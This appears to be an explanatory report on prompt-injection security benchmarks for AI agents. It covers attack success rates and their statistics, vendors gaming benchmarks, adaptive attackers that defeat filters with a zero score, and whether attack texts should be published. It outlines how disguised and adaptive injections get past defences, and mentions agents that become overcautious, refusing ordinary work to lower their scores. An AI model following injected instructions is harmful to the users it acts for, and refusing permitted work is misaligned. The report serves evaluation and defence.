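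### How many runs are enough?

An ASR of zero can come from a product that is quite easy to attack. A Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. When no attack succeeds in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

If none of 20 runs succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3.84 ÷ 23.84, or about 16%. The limit falls to 7% with 50 runs and 1.9% with 200, and reaching 1% takes about 380 runs without a success. Each pairing in Security Arena's main experiment had only five battles per scenario, so even a result of 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate of 43%.

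A larger follow-up, with 60 battles per defender and scenario, confirmed two differences that the totals did not show. The password attack succeeded 30 times against Opus, 6 times against GPT-5.4 and 3 times against Gemini. The attack using forged reviewer scores succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. A buyer worried about secrets should therefore rank Opus and Gemini differently from one worried about fake authority.

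NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse different kinds of performance or misstate the uncertainty. For instance, 200 runs might consist of ten scenarios repeated 20 times each. Those runs could give a fairly precise ASR for the ten scenarios but much less information about how the system would handle a new attack. A tester should report the number of both runs and distinct scenarios.

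### A ranking that may be upside down

The consistency analysis by Li and colleagues seemed to show that agent safety benchmarks rank models in unrelated orders. They planned to test each of twelve models on 50 cases from AgentHarm, 50 from InjecAgent and 250 from AgentDojo, and they took existing results from ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet targets. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 100% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 40%, but the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench.

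The AgentDojo scores are probably reversed. Sakib and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 403 AgentDojo cases with the attack in returned text, and no attack succeeded. The attack texts may have differed, but a standard attack that worked less than half the time against GPT-4o is very unlikely to have worked every time against three leading models.

Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate (ASR) as one minus the "security" score from AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. Inspect Evals' documentation for AgentDojo defines that score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but also calls it the "targeted attack success rate", which is the opposite. If the software reported the share of attacks that succeeded, subtracting it from one would have given the share that failed. Li and colleagues defend the 100% scores by pointing out that models ranked similarly across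 AgentDojo's workplaces, but the rankings would be just as similar if every score were reversed.

The correction would greatly change the measured agreement between the benchmarks. For the 11 models with complete results, the published rounded scores give a Kendall's W of about 0.19 with the usual adjustment for ties, somewhat above the reported 0.10. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises it to about 0.56. Much of that agreement comes from Grok, which would then be worst on all four benchmarks. InjecAgent adds little information, since ten of the 11 models scored zero. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks disagree, and settling the question would require the raw AgentDojo logs.

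### Models that change behind the same name

Most companies use a model through its provider's service, and the provider can change the model, its filters or its default settings without changing the name. Jain and colleagues requested models by name but couldn't verify which revision answered. When Opus attacked Gemini with forged reviewer scores, it won 11 of 20 battles in one set and 47 of 60 in another. Chance or a change to either model could explain the difference, but it's impossible to tell which from the records.

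The shop can request a dated model version where the provider offers one, and repeat an anchor run on the same benchmark version to look for changes in the model. Small checks will miss many of them. If the ASR rises from 20% to 30% with 100 independent runs each time, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so the shop couldn't tell whether the model had changed.

### What a published score must state

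Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard for agent benchmarks that includes the attacker's powers, results on harmless tasks, confidence intervals and checks on judging models. For two attack success rates to be comparable, each should come with at least:

- the benchmark version, and any scenarios or runs left out
- the model's dated version, the service that ran it and the dates of the test
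- the harness, system prompt and defences, and whether the score is for a model or a complete product
- where the attacker could write, and what the attacker knew
- the source of stored attacks, or the model and instructions behind live ones
- the attempt budget, the ASR after one attempt and after the full budget, and what each side remembered between attempts
- the exact success check, whether a higher score is better or worse, and any judge's error rates for each system
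- the number of scenarios and runs, with a 95% interval
- benign utility with the same model, harness and defences

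## How can vendors game a public security benchmark?

A vendor can publish every item on that list and still have a misleading score, because it can fit its product to the test. Suppose a company wants to sell the shop a filter for incoming emails. Every Friday, its developers run the filter against AgentDojo and keep whichever changes lower the ASR. After a year, the filter may stop AgentDojo's attacks very well but other attacks no better than before. This is overfitting. It can happen without any intent to mislead, and teams sometimes find it in their own work. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of its attack detector did well on data like its training data but had an F1 score of only 0.46 on a separate dataset. An F1 score of 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms.

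Overfitting becomes gaming when a vendor knows that the score overstates the protection and advertises it anyway, or arranges the test to get such a score. A buyer sees the same number in both cases and can rarely prove intent. Each route does leave a trace, though:

| Route | Why the score looks good | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Training on published attacks | The model recognises the test | Protection is much weaker against new attacks |
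| Tuning a filter to known phrasing | The filter blocks familiar wording | Reworded attacks get through |
| Refusing too much | An agent that does little can do little harm | Benign utility falls |
| Submitting a special configuration | The tested product is safer than the one on sale | An ordinary customer's copy scores worse |
| Testing many private variants | The vendor publishes only the best result | The score gets worse on a rerun |
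| Choosing the kindest fork or version | The cases are easier or the checks laxer | The version is missing, or differs from the one rivals used |
| Writing the benchmark | The author chooses the attacks and the checks | The results recommend what the author sells |

There is no publicly proven case of a vendor deliberately gaming an LLM security benchmark. The proven cases come from antivirus testing, and the best-documented dispute in AI is about a ranking of general-purpose chatbots.

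### Antivirus products that changed for the test

On 30 April 2015, three antivirus testing labs accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them a product that behaved differently from the one its users had. According to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, the product had just tied for first place in a test by AV-TEST, one of the labs. The test copies detected malware with an engine that Qihoo licensed from a Romanian company, Bitdefender. The version for ordinary users had that engine turned off and used Qihoo's own instead. The labs said this would give users considerably less protection, and they revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

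Users could change the engine settings, but most never do, so the labs insisted on testing the defaults, as The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) explains. An LLM vendor could similarly turn on a strict filter for the benchmark but leave it off by default, so that customers have to find and enable it.

The labs were easy to mislead because they got the software, which wasn't widely available outside China, from Qihoo itself. Computerworld reports that they had to ask several times before they got confirmation that the configurations differed. Qihoo argued that Western tests misjudge software that is common in China, and that all Chinese security companies modify their products for foreign labs. It also denied having sent the labs a different version, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms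 in software dispute*, and withdrew from their tests. The denial is hard to reconcile with the claim that all Chinese security companies modify their products.

A week later the same labs penalised Tencent, whose product skipped the files that AV-TEST used to measure speed. The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) reports that the list of skipped files seemed to change whenever the testers changed their programs. Malware could also hide in the skipped files. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reports that performance dropped significantly once the testers renamed their tools. Testers can check a prompt-injection filter the same way, by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, and seeing whether the score changes.

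The closest AI case, from April 2025, did not involve security. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranking's operator, Arena, later said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that Meta had customised this version to appeal to voters. Arena said it would add the publicly downloadable version, and it changed its rules.

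### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions of an assistant, each with a true ASR of 10%, in 200 runs per version. The best version will score about 6% by luck alone. If the vendor publishes only that result, the assistant will look safer than it is, even though every number in the report is accurate.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. To measure the benefit of testing several variants, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097,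 with nine models in between.

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It dismissed the paper's simulations, which had suggested gains of 50 to 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the identical models' margins of error overlapped. Arena did agree to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes, if the provider tested more than ten variants in parallel.

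Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena is probably right that the simulations exaggerated the effect. But the overlapping margins don't refute the complaint, because a provider that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena is also right that picking the best variant is reasonable product development, as long as customers get that variant.

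A fixed security benchmark gets no new votes, so Arena's strongest argument doesn't apply to it, and a lucky score stays until someone reruns the test. A vendor could avoid this problem by choosing a version, rerunning it and publishing only the second result, along with the number of versions it tried. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules for Chatbot Arena that would make every score permanent and limit each provider to testing perhaps three variants at once.

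### Suspicions about training data

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrail models, which classify requests as safe or harmful. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Young suspects that the model's training data included the public prompts.

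The drop may have causes other than memorisation. There were only 145 new prompts, and many were disguised as business or research requests, which may be harder to recognise. More than a third of the public prompts also appear to have been harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets most prompts through would do worse on the new set even if it had memorised nothing. A small drop doesn't guarantee that a guardrail works well. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it was one of two guardrails that sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of blocking it.

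*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that probing a closed model can't verify that a benchmark was absent from its training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether the model was trained on it. New test cases don't fully solve this, because the model may recognise a familiar template even if it has never seen the text.

Singh and colleagues tested how much familiarity with similar questions can help by training models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and testing them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a poor substitute for live voting because it has a fixed set of 500 questions and uses a model as the judge. But security benchmarks are often fixed too, which makes the experiment more relevant to them.

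### Defences that look perfect against fixed attacks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed a simple filter and then tried to break it. The filter is a language model that rewrites whatever a tool returns, leaving out suspected injections. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate was 0% on AgentDojo and τ-bench and at most 0.3% on InjecAgent. The team claims perfect security on all four benchmarks it used, although it reports a rate of 16.3% on Agent Security Bench, which it blames on that benchmark's success check.

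The team then tested the filter on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using stronger attacks whenever earlier ones failed. AgentDojo's existing attack never worked. Fixed attacks that disguised their purpose succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Adding an attacking model that had information about the defence and could revise its attempts over ten rounds brought the total to 30%. Against PromptArmor, a rival defence, the attack success rate rose from 8% to 75.5%. Almost all of that increase came from the disguised attacks, so a fixed benchmark with more varied attacks would have revealed much of the weakness.

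Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found the same pattern in a broader test of ten defences. AutoDojo keeps the tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces the fixed attack with a model that revises its attack over six rounds. It doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only how often each attempt worked. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini as the agent, the ASR rose against these four defences:

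| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard still has some value, since the adaptive attack succeeded more often, 52.4% of the time, with no defence. These results don't show that anyone deliberately tuned PIGuard to AgentDojo, but they do show that a defence with a score of zero can still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

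A vendor can report a low attack success rate (ASR) by testing its defence on a model that already resists the attack. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time. A vendor could add a filter that does nothing to that model and report almost complete protection. Publishing the ASR measured without the filter would expose this.

A vendor could also get a better score by choosing a benchmark with precise user requests. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified everything, and 54.2% of the time when the agent had to get its instructions from what it read, as in "do the tasks on my list".

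Defences that limit what an agent can do held up better. DRIFT, Progent and ROPE kept the ASR at or below 11% for every type of request. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also helped design ROPE, so an independent team should check ROPE's result. Two of them also worked on PIGuard, which did badly, so they weren't simply protecting their own work.

### What the countermeasures catch

Adaptive attacks are the best way to expose a filter that recognises only familiar wording. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences, most of which had originally reported an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of the twelve. But adaptive attackers can also miss weaknesses. The two also cite a result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but one restricted to a single technique in only 36%. Against some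 weak defences, AutoDojo's adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one. Testers should therefore run both fixed and adaptive attacks and report the higher ASR.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to avoid adaptive tests. VentureBeat compares OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, measured against known attacks, with the 31.5% attack success rate (ASR) that Anthropic reported against an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments. A buyer who read OpenAI's score as an ASR of 3.7% and compared it directly with Anthropic's would penalise the company that ran the harder test.

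A vendor with an overcautious product could choose a benchmark that doesn't measure utility, such as InjecAgent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested an injection detector that looked good on InjecAgent. When they tried it on τ-bench, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. Reporting utility beside the attack success rate catches this excessive refusal.

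A buyer can check a vendor's declared configuration, but a declaration wouldn't have stopped Qihoo if the company had been willing to give a false one. The buyer can avoid this problem by testing the copy it would actually use, with the settings a new customer gets.

New scenarios expose memorised answers, at least until vendors have had time to learn the new scenarios too. They have to differ from the old ones in more than names and amounts, or a model that has learned the template will still recognise them.

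### When is it fair to train on public attacks?

A vendor can reasonably argue that it should use published attacks to improve its product. Criminals can read them too, and a customer would be right to complain about a filter that missed a well-known one. An evaluation therefore needs to check whether the protection also works against attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

The November 2026 study described by Zorz also introduced PIPETTE, which rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques. It then trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained this way. Attackers that could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen for being vulnerable. One trained agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (65.0%, up from 61.9%), so it hadn't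 become safer by refusing work.

Training a model to resist one kind of injection can also make it more vulnerable to another. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted. A test that covered only tool results would have shown an improvement.

To test for carry-over, the vendor first has to freeze the product and say which attacks it trained on. Testers then need new wordings of those attacks, techniques that weren't in the training data, and an adaptive attacker. They should run each set with and without the defence and calculate the share of successful attacks that it prevents:

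protection = 1 − (ASR with the defence ÷ ASR without it)

Suppose a filter lowers the ASR of public attacks from 40% to 2%, which is 95% protection. If it lowers the ASR of new attacks from 30% to 6%, protection is still 80%. If it lowers that ASR only to 27%, protection is 10%, and the public score greatly overstated it. Measuring the ASR without the filter shows whether the new attacks were simply stronger or weaker than the public ones, which Young's comparison couldn't show. The testers should also measure benign utility with and without the filter.

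Developers can do an easier version of this themselves by training without one whole dataset and then testing on it. Neves and colleagues cite a study in which the usual method, training and testing on parts of the same datasets, inflated a standard accuracy measure for detectors by up to 8.4 points.

### FrontierBreach, a benchmark written by a vendor

*The (testing) world turned upside down*, a 2017 paper on antivirus testing, says it is normal and even desirable for companies to test their own products against others, but warns readers to expect a marketing agenda when a company publishes the results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a current example. The company works on AI security, governance and vendor risk, and is separate from the research defence of the same name.

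FrontierBreach measures how often attacks succeed against agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The tasks come from GDPval, a published benchmark of professional work, and the attacks come from PromptArmor's own threat research. The leaderboard gives a 95% interval for each of 22 models and lists all of them as run at medium effort. Attack success rates range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The rate is 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, a difference well within the margins of error.

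This is more than many vendors disclose, but the margins of error may be too narrow. Every rate on the leaderboard is consistent with 210 runs. The leaderboard lists "k=5", which probably means five runs per scenario, so there may be only 42 scenarios. The published margins are about right for 200 independent runs, but repeats of the same scenario aren't independent. The leaderboard also doesn't show benign utility.

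PromptArmor benefits from high attack success rates because frightening results help sell security services. It advertises its leading success rates against every provider's best models as a strength of the benchmark, and says other benchmarks use outdated attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found existing attacks weak, so the criticism may well be fair. But a company that selects attacks for their success will get high rates even if an ordinary attacker would succeed much less often. PromptArmor has less obvious reason to favour one model over another, so its ranking of models is probably more trustworthy than its absolute rates.

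Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of StackOne Technologies, also say that existing benchmarks understate the danger. In their own benchmark of 215 scenarios, attacks on eight models without a guard succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time. They add that open-source guards were trained on the wrong kind of data, a finding that would benefit any company selling a competing guard.

An independent ranking offers only a partial check on FrontierBreach. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak each of four models, tested under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 did badly there as well. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, whereas FrontierBreach gives it an attack success rate of 33.3%. The two results don't conflict, because FAR.AI tested whether users could get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and FrontierBreach tests agents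 as they carry out tasks. Someone outside PromptArmor would have to run its scenarios to check its figures.

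## Which parts should be public, and who should run the rest?

Suppose the shop's team has collected 100 emails that trick its assistant into paying false refunds. If the team publishes them, other shops can test their own assistants, and outsiders can check the team's results. But criminals can also copy the emails, and vendors can tune their filters to them. If the team keeps the emails private, everyone else has to take its results on trust.

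### The case for publishing everything

Outsiders can find faults only in material they can see. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could read Agent Security Bench's code, so they noticed that the benchmark wrote the attacker's tool into the agent's plan. If its developers had published only scores, people might still believe that two thirds of its attacks work on GPT-4o.

Restricted release also tends to leave out small defenders. Experienced criminals can write their own attacks and large AI companies can pay people to write them, but the shop depends on what others publish. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest in which researchers attacked a defended email assistant. The contest's public dataset, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), contains 208,095 attack prompts from 839 participants, and the shop can use it without permission.

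*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader argument for openness. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because nobody has settled how to measure it. If experts disagree about the method, a trusted auditor's verdict settles little, and other people need the evidence itself. Security benchmarks have a milder version of this problem, since testers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

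### The case for holding attacks back

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the developer privately and publishes the details after it is fixed. That works less well for prompt injection, which may never be completely fixed. A company can train its next model to resist a published attack, but customers may keep using the old model for months.

Attack texts are also easy to reuse. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest, one template worked with only small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models, and using it would take no technical skill.

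Publishing an attack also makes it less useful as a test. Gray Swan, the company that runs the Arena, keeps its own benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

The two cases are strongest for different parts of a benchmark. Most of the errors that outsiders have found were in scenarios and success checks, while most of the danger is in the attack texts. A library can therefore release the parts separately:

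| Part | Benefit of publishing | Risk | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Others can rerun the test | Very little | Public |
| Scenarios | Others can judge their realism and fork them | Vendors tune to them | Mostly public, with some new ones held back |
| Success checks | Others can find wrong verdicts | Vendors learn what the checks miss | Public |
| Attack texts | Others can test and train defences | Criminals use them, and vendors memorise them | Private while they work on products in use |
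| Transcripts | Others can check individual verdicts | They contain the attack texts and sometimes other harmful content | Public with the attacks removed, complete for auditors |

A team that withholds its attacks can still prove that it didn't change them after seeing the results. It can publish a hash of the attack file before the test and the file itself once the attacks are out of date. Anyone can then check that the file matches the hash, though a match doesn't show that the team chose the attacks fairly.

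### How the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena divides its data

The Arena is the fullest example of partial release. Its first contest lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Contestants tried to make an agent do something harmful, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. They could write in only one place, such as the body of a marketing email, but they could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause.

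*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those rates look low partly because of how Gray Swan calculated them. Contestants could read the agent's reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and Gray Swan counted the rest as failures. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. The rates are also lower because an attack succeeded only if the agent's reply hid it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its ASR. Even against Opus, which had the lowest rate, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the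 37 scenarios in the final results.

Gray Swan selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which made a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. It then divided the material as follows:

| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The scenarios, harness and judging system, and 95 attacks |
| AI companies that took part | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
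| The UK and US government institutes | All the contest data |
| Anyone who asks | Gray Swan offers to test their system on the full benchmark |

The 95 public attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models in the tests. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says they can therefore be published without compromising proprietary systems. People who run Qwen get no such protection, and Alibaba isn't among the partners the paper names.

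Evidence that the attacks are harmless to closed models is also limited, because Gray Swan tried each attack only once per model. An attack that works 20% of the time on a closed model would have an 80% chance of failing its only trial.

This selection makes the public attacks nearly useless for testing a closed model, which will probably resist almost all of them. It also prevents a useful check for overfitting. If the shop randomly split its 100 emails into public and private halves, a filter that did much better on the public half would probably have been tuned to it. With the Arena's data, a closed model would do better on the public attacks even if its developer had never seen them. *b3*'s public attacks have the same drawback, because its developers withheld the strongest ones.

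### Can the hidden attacks stay hidden?

According to Dziemian, companies can train defences on their share of the data, while the held-out part keeps the benchmark sound. But Gray Swan divided the attacks by the model they beat, and similar attacks beat many models. One template that worked in 21 scenarios accounts for 63 nearly identical attacks. A company that receives the copies used against its own model and the open-weight models could learn to resist the held-out copies too. Holding out whole techniques would make the held-out part a better test of new attacks.

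Running a hidden test on a closed model also reveals it, because the attack text goes to the provider's servers, where the provider could record it. The tester can ask for an agreement that forbids recording, or treat each attack as secret only until its first use.

The contestants also know their own attacks. In an earlier contest in 2025, Gray Swan required participants to keep their submissions private only until 30 days after the event. A hidden set of contest attacks therefore needs regular replacement.

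The attacks that beat the most secure models are both the most useful for testing and the most dangerous to release. In the retests, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus.

### Later rounds, and sponsors that take the test

Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models, but the contest has run more often than that. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August.

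In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest had $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Contestants attacked models with their safeguards on, inside the harnesses that customers use, whereas in the first contest Gray Swan had asked companies to turn off their extra filters. Attack success rates from the two contests therefore can't be compared directly.

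Reflection entered its own model, Beam, in the contest it sponsored. Companies had also influenced the first contest. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios. Anthropic's models then had some of the lowest attack success rates.

There is little sign that sponsorship led to better scores. Amazon was a sponsor and helped design the scenarios, but 51% of the benchmark's attacks worked on its Nova 1 Premier in the retests, the second-worst result. Contestants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't easily favor a sponsor. Outsiders can also inspect the scenarios and the judging system for bias.

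The data may give participants a more lasting advantage. Anthropic can train on thousands of attempts against its own models before the next round, while a company outside the arrangement gets 95 attacks on Qwen. If the training carries over to new attacks, customers benefit and the better score is deserved. But part of the gap between companies would then reflect who received the data, so whoever publishes a score should state whether the developer had received attack data from earlier rounds.

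Gray Swan has commercial interests of its own. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI companies evaluations they can cite when they release a model. Gray Swan also sells protection for agents, and its public tracker lists a prompt-injection result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of its line of protected models. Buyers could judge Gray Swan's independence better from the share of its income that comes from companies it ranks than from the size of a prize fund.

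### MLCommons publishes the categories and hides the attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs a jailbreak benchmark through its AI Risk and Reliability working group. In 2024 the group included researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, civil society representatives, and experts from companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Some of these companies make models that the benchmark could test.

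Version 0.5 starts with 1,200 prompts from a public MLCommons dataset, which cover 12 kinds of risk. Testers first send the prompts to a model as they are and then send them again as jailbreaks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the drop in safety the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safety score without jailbreaks − safety score with jailbreaks

As with leak rates, buyers need both scores as well as the difference between them. A model whose score falls from 70% to 65% has a smaller gap than one whose score falls from 95% to 80%, but it is less safe in both conditions.

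MLCommons keeps the attack texts secret to avoid helping criminals. It also removed the names of the tested systems from the results. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* says that three systems earned the grade "Very Good" and none earned "Excellent", but a buyer can't tell which three. Anonymity is reasonable for a draft, especially since MLCommons considered its judges' error rates too high for high-stakes decisions. But outsiders can't compare the results with their own tests of the same products.

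Version 0.7, from February 2026, contains a method but no new scores. It sorts jailbreaks by how they manipulate a model and assigns each one to exactly one category. An auditor could then check how many attacks in a hidden set fall into each category without reading the attacks themselves. Fixed sorting rules will matter a lot because many attacks combine several techniques. The method also calls for measuring judges' errors separately for each family of attacks, since a judge with a good average can still regularly miss one family.

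As a next step, MLCommons wants attack code that others can use to regenerate and validate the test cases. Sharing this code while keeping the attacks secret will be hard, because anyone with the code could produce working attacks. MLCommons could give the code only to approved auditors, or publish only the code for attacks that no longer work.

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark was due in the first quarter of 2026, but in June MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a version 0.5 draft. The older MLCommons safety benchmark already had public results. The shop would learn little about poisoned emails even from a finished version of the current jailbreak design, because it tests single messages from a user.

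### Who could run the hidden part?

Government institutes can keep secrets and don't sell defences. The British and American institutes already have all the data from the first Arena contest. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US centre, CAISI, says the centre helped with the analysis and will use the data to improve its own tests. Staff from both institutes also co-wrote the Arena paper, so the institutes aren't a fully independent check on it.

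CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page. The centre has had three names since April 2025, when it joined Gray Swan's earlier contest as the US AI Safety Institute.

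NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of foreign systems. It also gives the centre the job of helping to ensure US dominance of international standards, so buyers outside the US might reasonably want a second opinion when the centre compares American and Chinese models.

A consortium such as MLCommons lets competitors watch one another, which makes it harder to favour one company. The competitors may still share an interest in easy tests or anonymous results. Universities have fewer products to protect, but their researchers often move on after publishing, and a hidden test set needs someone to guard and replace it for years.

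AI companies can build strong attackers and try them on models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built because its latest models had saturated common robustness tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so this low rate may partly reflect hardening against this particular attacker.

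In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, Sol's average attack success rate was 3.77%. On PromptArmor's FrontierBreach, the same model's rate was 33.3%. The tasks and attacks differ, so both figures could be right, but OpenAI benefits from a low rate and PromptArmor from a high one. A third party with access to both sets of attacks could find out why the rates differ.

Outside evaluators need independence as well as access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its findings. But Anthropic still chooses whom to admit. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether this approach will produce meaningful oversight. *This is how evaluators test if an AI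 model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and independence of outside evaluators generally.

The safest arrangement for a security benchmark is probably to give the same hidden test set to two organisations with different funders. If their results disagree, outsiders at least learn that something is wrong.

### Rules from antivirus testing

Antivirus companies and testing labs have faced the same conflict. Their joint body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), adopted a testing standard in 2018. The standard requires a lab to announce its plan before the test, disclose conflicts of interest, and let vendors comment on the plan and dispute results. The lab can keep its malware samples secret until after the test. AMTSO then reports whether the lab followed the standard.

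An LLM benchmark could copy most of this. The tester would publish the scenarios, checks, sponsors and attempt budget in advance but keep the attacks private. After scoring, each vendor could examine the attacks that beat its product and challenge any wrong verdicts. The vendor would then know those attacks, so the next round would need new ones. Advance notice could help a vendor prepare a special version, as Qihoo did for antivirus labs, so the tester should use an ordinary customer's account.

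The standard also shows the danger of letting tested companies help write the rules. In 2018 a testing company, NSS Labs, sued AMTSO and three vendors, alleging that they conspired to boycott labs that didn't follow the standard. NSS dropped the case in 2019. AI companies have similar power over testers, because they can close a tester's account. A testing standard should therefore require them to give access to any tester that follows the rules, even if they dislike its results.

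### A test collection without a ranking

Another way to reduce the conflict is to publish the whole benchmark without ranking anyone. Waldrep's *We built a test corpus for AI agent egress security tools* describes 72 cases for tools that inspect an agent's network traffic, such as a filter that stops a secret from leaving in a web address. A tool should block 56 of the cases and allow the other 16. Every file includes the attack and the correct verdict, and any vendor can add cases.

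Waldrep says there will never be a rankings page. Each vendor runs the cases and publishes its own results. Without rankings, vendors have less reason to tune their products to the cases, so the collection stays useful for finding faults. The shop could run all 72 cases on its own filter in private and fix whatever failed.

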